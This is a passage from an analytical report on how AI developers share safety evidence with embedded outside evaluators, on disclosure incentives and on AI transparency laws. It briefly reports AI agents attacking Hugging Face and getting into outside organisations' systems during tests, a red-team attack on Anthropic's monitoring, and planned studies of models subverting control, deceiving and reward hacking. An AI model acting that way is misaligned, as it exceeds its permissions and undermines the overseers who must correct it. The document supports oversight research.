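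The French technology site Clubic announced in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) that Anthropic would be unable to silence METR. That is accurate for METR's conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto, but Anthropic can still require what it calls narrowly defined redactions of the supporting evidence. The review that METR published in November came from the earlier project, under a broader rule that let Anthropic remove "any non-public information".

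SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, is in the first tier, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had raised its risk assessment on this subject after finding that its filters had been off. Anthropic's stated reason for its right of approval is that the relationship is new, not the subject, though there is a good argument for caution here, since a careless sentence about biological weapons could help someone build one.

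Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. This gives SecureBio an incentive to write a review that Anthropic likes, even if neither organisation intends this. Anthropic could weaken the incentive by stating in advance what an evaluator must do to get more access and publication rights, such as completing two reviews without a leak.

### OpenAI's four assessors

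OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained models.

Apollo Research asks the broadest question, which is whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training rewards such subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

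Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks for the work, starting in early December. They can request more access during that time, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

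METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says METR will set its own priorities within that run, and the two have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which will cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

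The table compares the four arrangements whose terms are best documented.

| | SecureBio at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member |
| Who pays | Unclear | METR; Anthropic supplies hardware and offices | OpenAI offers payment to all assessors | Transluce; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace |
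| Access | A review of one chapter of the August risk report | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees | A handful of models, selected internal tests, past transcripts |
| Publication rights | Needs Anthropic's approval | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Own report, but no results on internal-only models |
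| Grounds for redaction | Anthropic must approve the whole report | Narrowly defined | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to protest a redaction | None reported | Can question it publicly without revealing the content | Can explain how it affects the conclusions | Can say whether it meaningfully affected the conclusions, and can appeal inside OpenAI |

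The developer selects the evaluator in all four arrangements, so none has the random assignment used in Gujarat. The arrangements differ mainly in publication rights.

The most restrictive term at OpenAI is that Transluce's public report can cover only models OpenAI has released, even though Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If that model behaves worse than the released ones, the public will not learn it from Transluce. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company and also hears Transluce's appeals.

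### What a protest tells readers

The right to protest matters because it lets an evaluator tell readers that the company removed evidence the evaluator's conclusion relied on. Without it, a reader who finds nothing about a topic in a report cannot tell whether the evaluator found nothing, never looked or had to cut the passage. METR set out this right in its October statement of its approach to risk assessment and had the same right in its November review of Anthropic.

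How much readers can infer from a redaction depends on the permitted grounds for it. Suppose an evaluator wants to publish 100 pieces of evidence, 20 of which make the company look bad. With narrow grounds, the company removes 15 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 harmless ones. A reader who learns that the company removed a particular piece should then put the chance that it was unfavourable at 65% (15 out of 23). With broad grounds, the company might remove the same 15 and 40 of the harmless ones, and the chance falls to 27% (15 out of 55), only slightly above the 20% before the redaction. A company can therefore allow protests with little harm to itself if it also redacts a lot of harmless material.

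Apollo Research's rule against removing a finding just because it is unfavourable should help, but it is hard to enforce because most unfavourable evidence about an unreleased model is also confidential, so OpenAI will usually have another reason to remove it. Apollo Research can describe how a redaction affects its conclusions, which is more informative than the number of redactions alone.

In its October update, Anthropic justified using trusted evaluators instead of publishing everything by citing misuse and trade secrets, the same concerns it gives for its redactions. It aims for evaluators to understand as much as the company does, but the public would still have to rely on the evaluators. Cotra objects that people cannot develop safety standards from an expert's opaque judgment, because other researchers have to see the evidence to work out which measurements are good. Her argument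 is strongest for methods and results that would not help anyone build a weapon or copy a model, but a general right to redact non-public information covers those too.

### Talking to staff

Employees often know what auditors should ask about. They "help you find your blind spots", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a story with reporting by the US broadcaster NPR. METR has also treated conversations with employees as essential. In proposals published the day before Anthropic's announcement, it asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

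Apollo Research can speak freely only with OpenAI employees whom the company has approved, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee can therefore report a concern to Apollo in confidence only if they are already on the approved list.

Apollo Research can publish information from these conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

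For example, suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in October. If Apollo Research has access to the monitoring records, it could look for the gap there and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap, and can publish it if OpenAI does. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo Research can report the refusal, but readers may not learn what the engineer said.

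The rule reasonably aims to keep evaluators from publishing rumours as findings, since employees can be wrong, as Anthropic's staff were about their filters. It also protects the engineer from having a private remark appear in a public report. But an evaluator could meet both aims by asking a second employee or by quoting the remark anonymously as unconfirmed, and neither would give the company a say in whether the public hears of the remark.

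### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a few weeks before the agreements, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said the three had violated "our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

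Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outsiders. He feared that the company would cut corners on safety if its staff stopped talking to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The two accounts may describe the same conduct. An employee who tells an evaluator something useful outside the approved channels has probably also shared sensitive information, and a company can enforce its confidentiality policy for ordinary reasons. CNBC's report does not establish what the three employees shared or with whom, so it is not enough to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

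The dismissals could still affect later audits. Employees don't know exactly why people were dismissed, so the cautious response is to say less to any evaluator. A list of approved employees could reassure the people on it that they may talk, but it also confirms that everyone else needs permission.

### The September pledge and the November terms

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". The November agreements do not provide it. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements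 as fulfilling the voluntary White House accord it signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

Apollo Research had made the case for more access seven weeks earlier, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argued that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which originated much earlier in development. It called for access equivalent to an employee's, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on its models.

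The terms it then accepted meet some of these demands. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research will receive code, datasets and training records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query partly trained versions. Apollo needs this access to study problems that arise before release. It will find procedures and norms much harder to study, because it will deal only with a list of approved employees and won't see how staff talk to each other. OpenAI can also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not because the information would make the company look bad.

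OpenAI's defence is that nobody has yet established standards for this kind of work, and Anthropic said the same in September. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed a year of smaller reviews, in which METR learned what to ask for and Anthropic learned that METR could keep secrets. A company that gave four organisations unrestricted access on the first day would have little idea which information they needed, and one leak could end the experiment for everyone.

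This is a good argument for starting small, but it does not explain every term. A short pilot could still allow private conversations with any employee who wanted them, or let Transluce state in general terms whether an unreleased model behaved worse than the released ones. METR was also not new to OpenAI, since it had tested the company's models since GPT-4 and had just investigated the company's worst known incident.

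Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilot but also insist that it falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI did it voluntarily, and he considers the evaluators credible. The agreements also make an important improvement on the 2025 contracts by letting Apollo Research publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, the kind of information the older terms had made confidential. Apollo treated this right as essential, and it let outsiders compare the November terms with Altman's promise within days.

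OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce's record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused will be public by then. The pilot will have been a step towards Altman's pledge if OpenAI grants the requests it refused the first time, but if it refuses them again, the lack of standards will be a much weaker excuse.

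## What makes developers share voluntarily

A developer that lets outsiders examine its models takes on costs it could have avoided. It will usually do this only if it expects to gain more than it loses, compared with staying silent:

trust and sales + insurance + investment + recruitment + avoided regulation > trade secrets + liability + misuse + unfavourable comparison

If a company shares its safety results, customers may trust it and buy more, insurers may agree to cover it, and investors may pay more for its shares. Researchers who worry about safety may prefer to work there, and legislators may see less need for new rules. But rivals may copy what it publishes, an injured customer may use a published result to prove that the company knew of a danger, and attackers may learn which safeguards are weak. A company that publishes its failures can also look worse than a rival that has more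 failures but publishes none.

Developers gain more from sharing if people treat silence as bad news. Leaders who care about the public may also share evidence even if it costs the company money.

A developer can benefit from showing evidence to one audience but not to another. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for a moderately worrying test result.

| | Publish everything | Show an evaluator, who publishes a conclusion | Tell only the government |
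|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and sales | +6 | +4 | 0 |
| Insurance and investment | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Recruitment | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Avoided regulation | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| Trade secrets | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| Liability | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Misuse | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unfavourable comparison | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | −2 | +5 | +1 |

This company would bring in an evaluator, mainly because rivals would learn much less than from full publication. If customers didn't care either way, the total for bringing in an evaluator would fall to 1, no better than for telling only the government.

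Four conditions make sharing more attractive:

- Customers, investors, staff or officials reward the company for sharing, or penalise it for refusing.
- The company can show the evidence without giving it to rivals or attackers.
- Its rivals share as well, or nobody ranks the companies against each other.
- It can limit the damage if the evidence turns out to be bad.

### Four companies and one evaluator

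The terms of METR's pilot in February and March 2026 let companies protect their secrets, avoid comparison with each other and limit the damage from a bad finding. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and the pace of progress. According to a later METR progress report, METR also drew on companies' private reports of agent misbehaviour and on their statements that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

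METR also used findings from its employee's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration separately from the pilot, so a single employee can sometimes get a company to share more.

METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could use publicly, and they could remove or anonymise details about themselves, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits after they commented.

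METR said that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, but METR itself judged what was important. Companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where these had been removed.

These terms helped the companies protect their trade secrets. METR also assessed each company as a whole over a fixed period, instead of a single model just before its launch, so a bad finding was less likely to delay a product. The companies benefited from giving so much access, too. METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

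### Leaving without notice

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone.

Suppose a company expects to gain 1.5 from appearing in a reassuring report. It sees a 20% chance that the assessment will uncover something serious, and it would lose 10 if METR published that. If the company cannot withdraw, joining is worth 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.8, so it declines to join. If it can withdraw unnoticed, it loses nothing from a bad finding, and joining is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2.

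The company might join even if it could only leave publicly. If the embarrassment of leaving openly counted as a loss of 5, joining would still be worth 0.2. But if the chance of a serious finding were 30%, joining on those terms would be worth −0.45, and the company would join only if it could leave silently. The option of a silent exit therefore matters most for the companies with the most reason to worry, which are also the ones an evaluator most wants to see.

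The drawback of letting companies withdraw anonymously is that readers can conclude very little from a company's absence. Suppose 2 in every 10 developers have a serious problem, and METR invites 10 of 20 developers. All ten join, but the two with serious problems leave after METR finds them. Readers see 8 names and 12 absences. Of the 12 absent developers, 4 have a serious problem, or 33%, compared with 20% before the assessment. If METR had named the two that left, readers would have known which companies to worry about and would have had no added reason to suspect the ten that were never invited.

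In the example, readers learn something from the eight names because a company with a serious problem would have left. They would learn less if some such companies stayed and relied on redactions. In the real pilot, a fifth company could have joined in February and left in April without changing METR's list of participants.

### No ranking, and few quarrels

METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. This meant that no company risked finishing last, but also that the safest one got no credit for it. Customers could not use the report to choose between the participants, so the companies probably did not join to win sales from each other.

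Each company in METR's pilot also gained public credit for taking part and a private report it could use for its own decisions. The companies may also have wanted METR's goodwill, or an example of voluntary oversight to show legislators. METR described the pilot's terms but not the companies' motives, so these reasons are inferences.

METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and METR's judgement calls along the way. For example, it said it had set a relatively high bar for which redactions to contest. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful editor would cut such claims anyway. But if METR would have kept a flattering claim of the same quality, the report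 leans slightly in the companies' favour, and readers cannot tell by how much.

METR called the pilot an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which companies could approve certain reports, but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It wants clearer standards in later assessments for what companies must disclose. Such standards would make an absence or a redaction easier to interpret, but would also give a company worried about its results less reason to volunteer.

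### Why two rivals tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. Both published their results on August 27, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in its own account (OpenAI, 2025).

Neither company revealed much that it wanted to keep secret. Each tested only models that the other had already released, through the same interface that paying developers use. Anthropic's staff could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. The companies relaxed some filters around their models that would otherwise have blocked the tests, and exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings.

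Some of the results were still unflattering. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were often more willing than it expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of questions in its tests for made-up facts, which reduced errors but made the models less useful. Anthropic also reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were, overall, aligned as well as or better than its own models.

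Bowman and colleagues explained that much of the work on safety tests happens inside companies, which publish it late or never, so each company can develop blind spots. Designing a test scenario involves so many choices that no single team can try them all. OpenAI found it useful that some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects OpenAI did not prioritise, such as whistleblowing and spirituality.

Reciprocity also offset some of the sales each company could lose from the exchange. Suppose a company learns something worth 2 when the other tests it, but a published flaw costs it 3 in lost sales, 2 of which go to its rival. If only one company is tested, it ends up with 2 − 3 = −1. If both are tested, each also gains 2 in sales from the other's published flaw and ends up with 2 − 3 + 2 = +1.

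Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had more access to them. But they printed results for both companies' models side by side, accepting more comparison than METR's pilot allowed. The timing also helped OpenAI, which had launched GPT-5 earlier in August and could say it had improved on several of the weaknesses.

OpenAI cited Anthropic's results as outside support for its reasoning models. Praise from a rival is more convincing than praise from a supplier, because a rival has a reason to look for faults. But both companies knew they were about to publish results on each other's models, which may have encouraged them to be polite. Both gave their reasons in their own posts, where neither had reason to mention good publicity as a motive.

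The exchange therefore supports the view that rivals will share if both are exposed and only minor secrets are at stake, but it is not evidence that they would do the same with unreleased models.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September, after a summer of incidents, Amodei and Altman promised to bring evaluators inside their companies. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during tests. At the end of the month both companies signed the White House accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

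Reputation explains the timing well. Anthropic and OpenAI had just had an embarrassing summer, and both were expected to go public. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) cited experts, analysts and former government evaluators who thought the companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from present problems such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models.

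Staff were another audience for the pledge. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that Amodei wrote his September essay after researchers left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology. A company that loses researchers over safety may also struggle to replace them, so the pledge could have helped with recruitment, though nobody has published evidence that it did.

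Fear of regulation, at least of new federal rules, is a weaker explanation. President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and shown little interest in regulating AI. Both chief executives were also asking for regulation, which a company that mainly wants to avoid rules would not usually do. OpenAI's representatives argued that companies need independent auditors if the government won't regulate. But the companies may have expected the midterm elections to make new rules more likely, which would give them a reason to show legislators a version they could accept.

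The best evidence that Anthropic's position reflects conviction is that it predates the July incidents. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing by outside experts. The Decoder reports that he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and wanted a government agency to be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic had also supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois.

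However, a law would place the same burdens on Anthropic's competitors, so supporting one puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than inviting evaluators in alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The companies' leaders have been less willing to act on any convictions they hold when competitors do not face the same burdens.

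Anthropic probably favoured outside testing out of conviction, while the incidents, the departures and the coming share sale help explain why it made the pledge in September. Reputation seems to have mattered more to OpenAI, because it followed a competitor's promise within days and then agreed to terms that fell short of it. This evidence is circumstantial. A better test will come after the share sales, when both companies will need less goodwill from new investors. If they keep or widen the evaluators' access then, conviction will look like the better explanation.

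The events of the summer also changed the evaluators' bargaining position. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the spring pilot had written that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator". By October, CNBC was reporting that the industry wanted small non-profits to come to its rescue. METR then obtained better publication terms from Anthropic than it had in the pilot. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the new arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic invited its inspectors and could presumably send them away.

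### How much companies disclose overall

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose each of 100 specific facts, such as how much computing power they used for training. The researchers asked the companies to write their own transparency reports. Six, including Anthropic, did not, so the researchers gathered public information about them instead.

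The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies for information. They wrote reports for the first time that year, and on average they revealed new facts on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. They had little to lose by revealing some of these facts. For example, several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data, and so had no working conditions to disclose.

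The drop in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But well-known companies they had scored before also did worse, with Mistral losing 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. A few of the changes clearly reflected less disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but no longer did so in 2025.

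Most companies report some tests of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suggest these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to be especially open. If they are right, a poor ranking hurts a company, but a top ranking brings few extra sales. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concludes that a company's openness depends mainly on how much it chooses to prioritise transparency, not on industry-wide incentives.

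The Future of Life Institute measures safety practices more broadly. For the July 2026 edition of its assessment, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to June 3 and a 35-question survey. The table shows each company's overall score, on a scale of 0 to 4.3, and its grade for sharing information.

| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
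|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | No |

The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Companies with worse practices may prefer to say nothing, which would explain the pattern, but the scoring also contributes to it. Answering earns credit under information sharing and gives the experts more evidence of good practice. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored almost the same, although only Z.ai answered.

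The number of companies answering has not grown. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight had answered for the previous edition. xAI then stopped answering, and its grade fell from D to F. Four companies' grades fell between the two editions, three stayed the same and Meta's rose. The institute added two indicators and one reviewer, so small changes in grades mean little. The grades also measure safety, so a company's grade can fall without the company becoming more secretive.

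Unlike METR, the institute names every company that does not respond, and the press repeats the names. Four of the nine companies still refused, so embarrassment was evidently not enough to persuade them. Mistral, which finished last, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models (*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify. A company that rejects the criteria can expect some of its customers to do the same.

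The institute can rank companies because it doesn't need their permission, but it relies mainly on what they choose to publish and acknowledges that it cannot independently verify their claims. METR saw private evidence but avoided ranking the companies. A customer therefore cannot learn from either organization which of the four companies in METR's pilot is safest based on internal evidence.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

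There is some evidence that having business customers makes developers more open. The three companies with the highest transparency scores, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and they averaged 78. But Wan and colleagues also class Amazon as focused on business customers, and it is in the middle group, which averaged 36. The top three may also have fewer valuable secrets to protect, since none of them is among the companies the Future of Life Institute selected for its index, most of which it chose for their highly capable models.

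The gap between companies that sell to businesses and other companies is widest for disclosure of the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies selling to businesses earned about five times as many points in this area as the others. Business customers may want to know where training data came from because they fear copyright claims. That concern would create demand for openness about data, but not for evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

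The case that insurers could encourage developers to share rests on argument rather than evidence. Suppose an insurer sees a 2% chance that a developer will face a claim of $500 million. It would have to charge at least $10 million to cover the expected loss. If an audit convinced the insurer that the chance was 1%, it could charge $5 million. The developer would then have good reason to pay $1 million for the audit, which is roughly the lowest price that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at their second level. But an insurer that excludes AI harms altogether cannot reward a developer for passing an audit.

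The evidence that investors influence voluntary sharing is mostly about timing. Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges when they were preparing to sell shares, but nobody has shown that investors paid more because of the pledges. Anthropic admitted in its stock-market filing that it had crossed its own line, but this is weak evidence of voluntary sharing because legal rules govern what such filings contain.

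If insurers, buyers or investors valued these checks highly, some would presumably be paying for them. Most evaluators are non-profits, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". Money may be scarce partly because customers can benefit from a published evaluation without paying for it, so each waits for someone else to fund it.

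Another reason may be that the results are not yet useful enough to buyers. Researchers told NPR that tests often cannot predict how AI systems will behave in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested. A hospital that cannot tell from a test how a model will perform with its own patients has little reason to pay more for a model that passed.

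### Telling only the government

Companies share some evidence with governments that they keep from the public, such as OpenAI's safeguard prototypes and Anthropic's live filter scores. The companies got vulnerability reports in return, so they benefited even though customers saw none of the evidence.

The main risk to a developer that shares information with a government is that the government can act on it. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, within days of the model's public release. AFP describes the measure as a ban on releasing Anthropic's Mythos model to foreigners, and reports that the government lifted it on June 30. Neither account establishes whether officials relied on anything Anthropic had told them in confidence.

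Other developers may still consider the possibility that officials will respond to a disclosure by delaying a product. In the invented figures above, telling only the government was worth 1. If there is a 10% chance of a delay that would lose the developer 30, the expected loss is 3 and the total falls to −2. A government could reduce this expected loss by promising developers time to fix problems they report themselves, although it could hardly promise to leave a very dangerous model on the market.

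Confidential reports to officials do little for anyone else. Customers and insurers cannot reward a company for evidence they never hear about, so the company gains mainly technical help and better relations with officials. The Future of Life Institute looks at whether companies notify governments of serious incidents, but it must rely mostly on public commitments and known cases. It recommends that OpenAI commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses one of the company's risk thresholds. As long as such reports are voluntary, officials cannot be sure they are complete.

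## How legal duties change the choice

A law can change a developer's choice by making it illegal to withhold certain information. As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force for the companies that build the most capable models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All four laws require developers to publish or report some of what they know about their models' dangers, and Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit.

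### What a law can compel

| Duty | What outsiders gain | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | Results the developer already has | How hard staff tried; the results of tests nobody ran |
| Report to an authority | Evidence too sensitive to publish, including on models used only inside the company | Everything in the report, for customers and insurers; incidents that staff did not notice |
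| Admit an auditor | A check on the developer's claims and some view of its effort | Missing records; anything outside the audit's scope |
| Keep records | Evidence for a later investigation | Tests that staff never recorded |
| Protect staff who speak | Leads on withheld results and careless testing | Dangers that no employee knows about |

These duties work better together. Suppose a developer leaves a bad result out of a legally required report. An official who does not know about the test will not ask about it, but an employee who can safely speak to the official can point it out. If the company also has to keep records, the result will still exist when the official asks for it.

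None of the five duties requires anyone to look for unknown dangers. A law can do that only by requiring testing. The EU's act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The American laws require developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and then to follow that description.

### Who must show what

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes in detail how to meet those duties. Meta declined to sign it. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, but they have to demonstrate their compliance another way.

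The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws "very similar" in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits, and sees a de facto national standard emerging. The table measures a model's size by the number of calculations needed to train it.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ calculations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ calculations and yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
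| Shown to the public | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
| Shown to officials | A full report on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Risk assessments; incidents within 72 hours | Summaries as in California; incidents within 72 hours; the redacted audit report |
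| Outside check | External evaluation, with two exceptions | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| What the company may withhold | Commercial and security details from the public, but almost nothing from officials | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar grounds | As in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

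Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The developer can redact this report only where national security law requires it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can see what the model did and not only its score. Five samples are too few to catch occasional false records, but they could expose a test that was far too easy.

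The Code also requires independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is similarly safe to one the developer has already assessed, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. There are few such evaluators, so a developer may be able to use the second exception honestly. The AI Office could still test the model, because the act lets the Commission run its own evaluations or appoint experts to do so.

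### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises without copying anything or taking notes.

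The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and reports. A company with a dangerous model could pass this audit, as it could the procedural review that Anthropic has promised to commission. But an auditor could catch a company that had promised a safeguard and failed to apply it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a shift from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them to demonstrate that those processes work as intended.

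Illinois does less to protect the auditor's independence. It forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the results. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The act does not define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether the ban covers an auditor that has built much of its business on the developer's products.

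The company has 30 days to publish the audit report with redactions, and it sends the state the same redacted version, so the auditor may know more than the attorney general who enforces the law. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but the act doesn't explicitly give the auditor the right to object publicly to the redactions, which METR could do in its November review of Anthropic.

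### California's voluntary auditors

California enacted two more laws in September 2026 that help people judge auditors but do not require developers to hire one. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Both laws have the same weakness as the Illinois audits, because the developer can choose and pay the auditor.

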